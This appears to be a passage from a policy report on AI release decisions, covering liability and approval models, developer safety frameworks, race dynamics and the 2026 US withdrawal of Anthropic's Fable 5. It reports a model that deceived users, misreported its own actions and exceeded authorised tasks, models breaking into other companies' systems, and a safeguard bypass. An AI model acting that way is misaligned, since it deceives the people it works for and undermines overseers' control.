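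The argument for state approval depends on whose estimate of the risk is right. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society. If the developer's 0.1% is correct in the example, and its earnings equal the benefits of the release, a refusal wastes $400 million. If society's 1% is correct, a refusal saves $500 million. Wrongly refusing a release therefore costs nearly as much as wrongly allowing it, so state approval is better only if the regulator is at least about as likely as the developer to be right. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree.

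The case for acting before harm occurs is stronger when developers can't pay for all the damage they might cause. Compulsory insurance could also help, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate policies. In an appendix, they find that their two-stage policy still works when developers can't pay in full, while taxes on harm that has already occurred don't.

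The ranking of instruments is fragile, however. In a 2023 version of the same paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles concluded that neither approval nor compulsory testing was sufficient, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. The 2026 version, which has not yet been peer reviewed, focuses on disagreement about risk and reaches a different conclusion. A government that relied on either version would be accepting a judgement about what developers believe.

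Most of these models also give the authority society's own aims, Malladi's regulator being the exception. They don't allow for officials who want a lead over foreign rivals, and they assume that tests tell officials something reliable, which is a separate question for AI. Within those limits, they favour different arrangements under different conditions:

| Arrangement | Conditions that favour it | Conditions that count against it |
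|---|---|---|
| Liability | The developer can pay for the worst harm, victims can trace it, and the developer knows the risk better than government | The harm exceeds the developer's assets, or the developer underestimates the risk |
| Later withdrawal | Harm builds up gradually, use reveals it quickly, and government can undo the release | One sudden disaster would do most of the harm, or the weights are public |
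| Approval before any release | Nobody can undo the release, and tests beforehand are informative | Officials can't tell safe models from dangerous ones, or suffer for only one kind of error |
| Limited trial, then approval | Developers are too optimistic, and use by a few people reveals the danger | Even a small trial could cause a disaster |
| Free use in some sectors, delay in others | The possible harm differs between sectors, and the danger becomes clear with time | People learn mainly from use, or government can't enforce the limits |
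| Regulation combined with liability | Officials know too little to set the right rule, and developers can pay for only part of the harm | Other people receive most of the benefits, and lawsuits would stop developers from testing useful models |

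## How have developers used the power to decide?

A developer's caution shows in who inside the company can refuse a release, which models it held back and which promises it later changed.

### What developers know and how fast they can act

A developer has watched the model since training began. It has the results of the tests the model failed as well as those it passed, and it can examine the network's internal activity while the model runs. The developer can also change the model, whereas an outside authority can usually only accept or refuse it.

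Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI can now halt a model's output in its research systems 35 seconds after a stop order. A ministry that had to persuade a judge first could not act that fast. But a planned release rarely has to happen within hours, so speed is a better argument for letting developers withdraw a model than for letting them make the final decision to release it.

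Developers also lose money if a model fails. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks the companies should manage any safety risks themselves, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The companies spend heavily on this. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it. The commercial motive to prevent harm is strongest when the victims are customers, who can leave, and weaker when criminals use the model against somebody who never bought it.

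### Who can refuse a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether to release a model. It defines two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

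Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter terms.

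| Who | Power over a release |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends, but can't block or delay a decision |
| Chief executive, or someone he designates | Makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk |
| Board of directors | Can reverse the decision, with its Safety and Security Committee overseeing the process |
| Employees | Can report violations and ask for a summary of the test results |
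| Outside experts | Test or advise if OpenAI asks them to |

"Severe harm" here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It rules out a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But it refers to the same decision procedure, so the chief executive still judges what is acceptable unless the board steps in.

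OpenAI's board has formal power over releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticises OpenAI's restructuring, says the board's safety committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, which includes halting a release. As a reason to doubt this power, Caputo points to November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within days he was back and the board was being replaced. That dispute was not about a particular release, but it suggests that board members risk losing their seats if they overrule the chief executive.

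Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the advisory group. In August, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. This adds a step at which someone can refuse, but OpenAI wrote only that the advisory group "may" review these decisions, so the group's position seems no stronger.

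### Racing

The *Preparedness Framework* also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival did, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

This makes some sense, because withholding a dangerous model protects few people if criminals can already use a similar one. But the clause also ties OpenAI's standard to that of a less careful company, and staying above that standard requires little if the company has almost no safeguards.

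*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this pressure as a race between several developers to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A developer gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much it minds losing.

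If developers know nobody's capability, not even their own, each of them chooses

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1,

where n is the number of developers. Take μ = 1 and e = 0.8. Two developers choose a safety level of 0.625, which leaves a 37.5% chance of disaster. Five developers choose 0.25, and the chance rises to 75%. None of them wants a disaster, and if they minded losing much less (e = 0.2), all five would choose full safety.

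More surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely if two developers know each other's capability. The leader can then choose only as much safety as its lead divided by e, because if it chose more, the follower would cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.4 the leader chooses 0.5, and with a lead of 0.1 it chooses 0.125. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is about 59%, up from 37.5% when neither developer knows anything about capability. This is a reason to give some test results to government without also giving them to competitors.

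The percentages shouldn't be taken literally, though the direction of the effects is more believable. In the model only the first AI matters, while real companies sell competing products and regain a lost lead within months, so falling behind hurts them less.

There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices, which also depended on what the opponent did, how the game began and the fear of falling behind. If people risk their own winnings for these reasons, a company might more readily risk other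 people's safety, although volunteers in a game are very different from a board of directors.

Supporters of a race to artificial general intelligence often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that these supporters overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If the paper is right, developers could slow down out of self-interest once they recognised this, but in a true prisoner's dilemma they would need a rule that binds them all.

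### One optimist is enough

Developers can release a model too early even when they are neither competing nor selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who care only about the common good, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone takes the step more often than is best, because it happens whenever the most optimistic of them favours it, even if that person is wrong.

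Suppose five developers have similar models that are dangerous, and each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one releases.

Giving everyone a veto produces the opposite error. If each of the five also wrongly judges a safe model dangerous 10% of the time, they will block 41% of safe models.

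| Rule among five judges | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a safe model stays locked up |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting looks best by far, but rival companies don't vote on one another's releases. Requiring government approval is more realistic. If all five developers needed permission from one government, which also erred 10% of the time and judged this kind of model once, the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 41% to about 4%. The chance of wrongly keeping a safe model from the public would rise from almost nothing to about 10%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a dangerous release is than a needless refusal, and for open weights it may be much worse.

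This calculation assumes that developers' errors are independent. But developers use similar tests and hire from the same small group of people, so they will often be wrong together. In the extreme case where they always agree, the 41% falls to 10%. A government that relied on the developers' own results would add little, because it would often be wrong when they were.

The number of potential optimists also matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could build a frontier model today, but open weights and falling costs would let more of them try.

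Developers could correct for the curse themselves. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the value most. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse doesn't afflict every agent, since a rational one allows for its own fallibility. Suppose a model is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each of the five developers judges it correctly 90% of the time. A developer that looked only at its own tests would be 90% confident that the model was safe after a good result. If it learned that the other four had judged the model dangerous, its confidence should fall to about 0.1%. In practice it can rarely learn this, because a rival that hasn't released may have found a danger or may just not have finished.

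*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the proposed remedy, a norm against acting alone, on the grounds that even Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't support it. This is a fair objection to a general norm, but it is weaker for an act that nobody can undo, because the value of past dissent depended partly on people being able to abandon ideas that turned out badly.

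### What developers held back

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Its successor, Mythos 5, was also limited at first to vetted organisations, through Project Glasswing, according to RegulatingAI's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). In June the company introduced Fable 5, which had extra safeguards and was meant for wider use. Anthropic therefore gave up sales for a time because of a capability that many customers would have paid for, finding flaws in software.

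After its models broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Separately, it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI reserved the model's full hacking capabilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios.

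No law appears to have required these costly steps, but they also show how much room a developer has to interpret its own rules. Under the 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August the company let some training of Astra continue under the new controls and announced that it would revise the framework. That may have been reasonable, since OpenAI had not yet made a final determination and the controls were strict. Still, it was up to OpenAI to decide whether the model was Critical, whether the controls were enough and how to revise the rules.

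OpenAI refused more plainly in late September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual conference for software developers, where it would normally want to present a new product.

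It is less clear how cautious this choice shows OpenAI to be. Customers also dislike a model that does things they didn't ask for and then misdescribes them, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so waiting cost it less. A model that customers loved and that mainly endangered other people would be a harder test of a developer's caution, and Mythos Preview came closer to that.

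### What developers took back

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the race model's prediction that the leader chooses safety in proportion to its lead. Anthropic could reply that a pause by one company changes little if others carry on, and it did withhold Mythos Preview two months later. But a pledge that lapses when the race is close gives the least protection just when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners.

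OpenAI has also loosened its policy. It once promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025), but its current framework allows the release of a model with High capability if the safeguards are adequate. The practical difference may be small, since a dangerous capability with good safeguards could pose only a moderate risk, but the new wording leaves more to judgement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the change came shortly after reports that OpenAI had considerably shortened its safety reviews.

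Developers have also scaled back newer pledges. In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they get access to unreleased models, training data and staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of an employee's. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and none of the four organisations can stop a release.

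A voluntary commitment has some value, but less than its wording suggests, because the company that made it can rewrite it. Developers were more cautious in the second half of 2026 than the race model implies. But they were also under unusual scrutiny after a run of incidents, and it is too early to know whether the caution will last once a rival pulls ahead.

### What developers ask of government

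Both companies now want government to do more. Anthropic objected when the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but it supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". It takes the same position in its draft bill and its letter to California's governor.

In 2024, OpenAI was among the companies that opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier AI, and argued for self-regulation or for waiting for Congress. In September 2026, however, it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. After the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a spokesperson quoted in Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* asked for strong standards that apply to the whole industry, not just one company. Such rules could still let each developer make the final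 decision on releasing its models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the broadest appeal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: embedding outside evaluators in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman endorsed the idea of slowing down. One would expect developers caught in a race to support a slowdown, but in December AP still described it as unclear how far they would let a government enforce one.

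One objection is that such rules benefit large companies. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some chief executives want regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. His firm invests in start-ups, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A $20 million review would add 4% to the cost of a model that took $500 million to develop, but would double the cost of a $20 million model.

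A leading model is already so expensive to build that a rule limited to frontier models would add little to the existing barrier to entry. The rule would become a serious barrier if it also covered small models, or if dangerous capabilities became cheaper to reach and the rule was extended to those cheaper models. Some costs would also be lower for a smaller company. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, uses computing in proportion to the amount it monitors.

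A rule that benefits a company can still be a good rule, but the benefit is a reason to check whom each provision burdens. Anthropic's draft bill would let a court stop one of the company's own models, which is a real concession. But it would also ban suspensions by other agencies, which would protect Anthropic just after the government had restricted its models.

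## What happened when the US government intervened in releases in 2026?

Anthropic has wanted protection from suspension by other agencies since June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two new models. The company was already in a dispute with the Trump administration, but in that dispute the government wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models.

### The Pentagon wanted fewer limits

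The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred the military from using the models and defence contractors from using them in government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court.

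The dispute was about the use of models already on sale, not about a release, but it shows that the government isn't always the more cautious party. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit more, so a power to block releases would not have helped it, and the administration used its leverage as a customer instead. The dispute also led some people to suspect that the events of June were the government punishing Anthropic again.

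### A review that developers could decline

By May, officials were worried about new models that could find and exploit flaws in software much faster than before. On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order inviting developers to show such models to the government before release, but he dropped it hours before the signing. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), attributes this to concerns that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly raised. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14.

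Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June that cut the period to 30 days. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer networks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

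The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, not the public one. A developer that planned to give security firms access on 1 September could give officials access from 2 August, and might not release the model publicly until months later.

WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, concludes that the order gives the government no veto and leaves the timing of a public release to the developer. One clause bars reading the section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence, but it applies only to the order. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

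### Two models withdrawn in an evening

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations in the weeks before the launch to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

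Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way around them, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did the same day, Fortune (2026) reported.

The next morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a company source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

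Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign nationals could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the department also threatened to prosecute the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover.

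The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension to AI models and access to them unprecedented. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

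### What evidence did the government have?

Sacks gave the administration's version in a post that Tom's Hardware reported. More detail comes from *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials. Their account differs from Anthropic's on several points:

| | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence was | Amazon's findings, which officials ran past the NSA and regarded as "proof" | A verbal account of a narrow bypass, and a report that Anthropic believed was the basis for the order |
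| What officials asked for | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model, which Amodei refused to do | Withdraw both models within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
| How serious it was | People who shouldn't have advanced hacking capabilities could get them | Other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities |

Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, argues in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the accounts of Sacks and Anthropic cannot both be true. They may be more compatible than he thinks. The unnamed officials said that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Sacks could reasonably call that a refusal, and Anthropic a request for evidence.

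The main disagreement is over how dangerous the bypass was. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that in the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model it tested could do the same. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that account is fair, the department's technical staff had more confidence in Fable's safeguards than the order suggests.

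Officials may instead have worried that a small gap in Fable's safeguards was a sign of larger ones. Those safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself had considered too dangerous for general release, and Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a general way past such safeguards eventually. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought a company that describes its product as a munition shouldn't be surprised if a government believes it. Anthropic answered that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

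More than 80 security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless. They argued that attackers could get similar capabilities elsewhere, while defenders had lost a useful tool. Krikorian points out that in a simulated attack run by Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview in three. But that comparison doesn't include Mythos 5, and ten attempts are too few to rank the two models.

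### Back online, with conditions

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and included their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He wrote in his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

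Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made Fable less useful to its intended users.

Lutnick obtained commitments from Anthropic beyond the repair. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the company agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these two models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, have its staff help officials test them, and provide a share of its computing power for government research.

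That same month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners and postponed the full public launch. Sam Altman wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal", but the company complied without an order like the one Anthropic had received.

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or came from an extreme concern for national security. A grudge against Anthropic wouldn't explain why officials restricted GPT-5.6, a model from its main rival, OpenAI, two weeks later. It might still explain why OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got a letter with a deadline, but that difference could also be because Anthropic's model was already in public use and OpenAI's was not.

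### From testing to self-policing

The agencies had until the beginning of August to design the voluntary framework. CBS News reported that the White House finalised it that month but kept it secret, so outsiders don't know what a developer agrees to when it takes part, or what happens if officials object to a release.

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have its board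 review the results. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

On 4 October, Trump created the White House AI task force to coordinate federal policy and keep the country's lead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force was to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes an interview in which Kupor said, "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," and suggested that auditors could report to company boards while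 officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement.

After meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House set deadlines for them. By 31 December, they were to hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls that monitor their models. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement that "minimum internal standards for internal controls" would follow by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on 31 December could therefore wait a month for the minimum standards.

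The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Nat Purser of the institute, quoted by AP, says models are becoming harder to oversee as they become more powerful. Supporters of the accord could answer that every large American developer joined it within a day, whereas Congress had not passed a law.

### Is the review voluntary in practice?

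In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) suggest that a Senate bill requiring approval before any release of an advanced model would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. They make the point in passing and don't list releases that waited for permission. Conner similarly describes the framework as de facto licensing, and Constantin reported in July that officials were choosing who could use new models.

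Developers can formally refuse, but any developer considering it knows that Lutnick took Fable 5 offline in one evening and can do it again, and that Michael has spoken of using export controls against companies that don't cooperate. When Trump signed the June order, BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that the industry still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory. The case of GPT-5.6 suggests that by the end of that month the system was already mandatory for the models with the strongest hacking abilities.

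The events of June fit a government power to override releases better than a requirement to approve them. Anthropic released Fable 5 without needing a licence, and officials stopped it three days later. OpenAI then deferred to officials because they had stopped that release so easily. If a developer declined the review, released its model anyway and kept it online, that would be stronger evidence that approval isn't required than the wording of the order.

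The government's power may also be weaker than it looks. Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a question to a model and gets an answer. Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to decide this. It had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month, and a long fight with the Commerce Department could have alarmed investors.

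Export controls also apply only to foreigners' access, so a developer that could verify its customers' nationality might have kept Fable running for Americans despite the letter. If Anthropic had published the models' weights on 9 June, the government could not have recalled them by letter.

### How well did the government respond to the news?

In the central bank model, an easier override improves the response to shocks. The government did respond quickly. Jassy spoke to Bessent on a Thursday, and by Friday night the models were no longer available. No approval regime could have acted faster, because the problem appeared only after the launch, and earlier tests with government participation hadn't led anyone to stop the launch.

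Relaxing the controls took longer. The first partners regained Mythos 5 after two weeks, and Lutnick lifted the remaining controls four days later. Keeping a model shut down needs a separate justification from shutting it down in the first place. Suppose Fable was worth $20 million a day to its users, and the bypass, if it was dangerous, would have caused $200 million of damage a day. A shutdown is then worthwhile as long as the chance that the bypass is dangerous is above 10%. An official with one credible report and a few hours to decide might put that chance at 30% and shut the model down. If tests then show that weaker models can find the same vulnerabilities, the estimate might fall to 5%, and the official should restore the model that day.

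These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the government's intervention is easier to defend on the first night than on the eighteenth day. The government may have had good reasons to wait, such as checking the new filter. It may also have used the time to obtain commitments about future models, and the danger from this bypass could not justify a delay for that purpose.

How quickly the government can act also depends on whether it hears about a problem. The warning reached the treasury secretary because Jassy happened to have a call scheduled with the White House. Had he not raised it, Amazon's report to Anthropic might have led to a new filter without any shutdown. Nobody can say whether criminals would have exploited the bypass before the filter was in place, so the lack of a known attack doesn't show that the order prevented one or that it was unnecessary.

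The administration's later actions make it harder to see a consistent policy, because it seems to have responded more strongly to the less serious incident. In June it withdrew two models over a bypass whose seriousness was disputed. By late September models had broken into other companies, and the administration asked the developers to police themselves.

A ban on foreign customers would not have prevented those break-ins, which happened during the companies' own tests. The accord was aimed at that problem. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes the companies' promise to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". But the accord relied on the companies to carry this out, when their existing controls had just failed.

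### What did developers learn to expect?

The government's actions in 2026 gave developers little basis for predicting whether officials would be strict or lax about the next release. In February, the government wanted fewer limits on military use. In June, it cut the review period by more than half, then shut down two models ten days later. Estimating how lax it was on average would have required separating hacking from other risks and foreign customers from the Pentagon, and the estimate would still have been a guess.

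Developers learned how easily the government could override them. Anthropic could not know how far it could go, unlike the bank in Eijffinger and Hoeberichts' model, because nobody had published a limit. Krikorian complains that there was no threshold, no written finding and no way to contest the order, and even someone who supported the shutdown could accept those complaints. OpenAI knew more two weeks later and, like the bank, gave way before officials could overrule it.

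Developers that can't tell where the limit is can protect themselves by leaving a wide margin, as Anthropic did when it accepted a filter that blocks harmless requests more often. They can also build good relations with officials. Some of what Anthropic offered the government, including earlier testing, should make releases safer. But a developer that believes its next release depends on those relations may also avoid criticising the government, which doesn't make releases safer.

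Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off foreign customers' access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. If Europe does so, future American orders will apply to less of the world's AI.

Anthropic's draft bill is the clearest sign of what the company learned from the events of June. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge to block a model. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department and weigh the harm that blocking the model would do. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, sees the bill as Anthropic protecting itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Commercial interest would explain the bill equally well, and Anthropic had supported a statutory power to block models before any of this happened. At the end of November,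 Amodei again proposed that government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

One administration's treatment of one company can't establish how other developers would react, especially when the two were already in court. But if Hashim is right, the government's use of an easy override without published rules led the company to campaign for one that is harder to use. Congress could adopt that proposal, which would then apply to every future government, including one with better evidence for intervening.

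## Can a government judge whether a model is fit for release?

In June 2026, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, appears to have tested Fable 5 a few days before the department forced Anthropic to withdraw it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, those tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

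A government can ignore good testers, but without them it has little evidence beyond the developer's word. To judge a model, it needs access to the model, skilled staff, computing power, knowledge of who might misuse the model, enough time, and a standard for what is safe enough.

### Access, staff and money

CAISI gets unreleased models through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent body, NIST. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. Testers need these versions to find out what a criminal could do after getting past the filters, because the finished product only lets them check whether the filters work.

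Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer that disliked the results could stop supplying models. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, has a stronger legal position because the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it.

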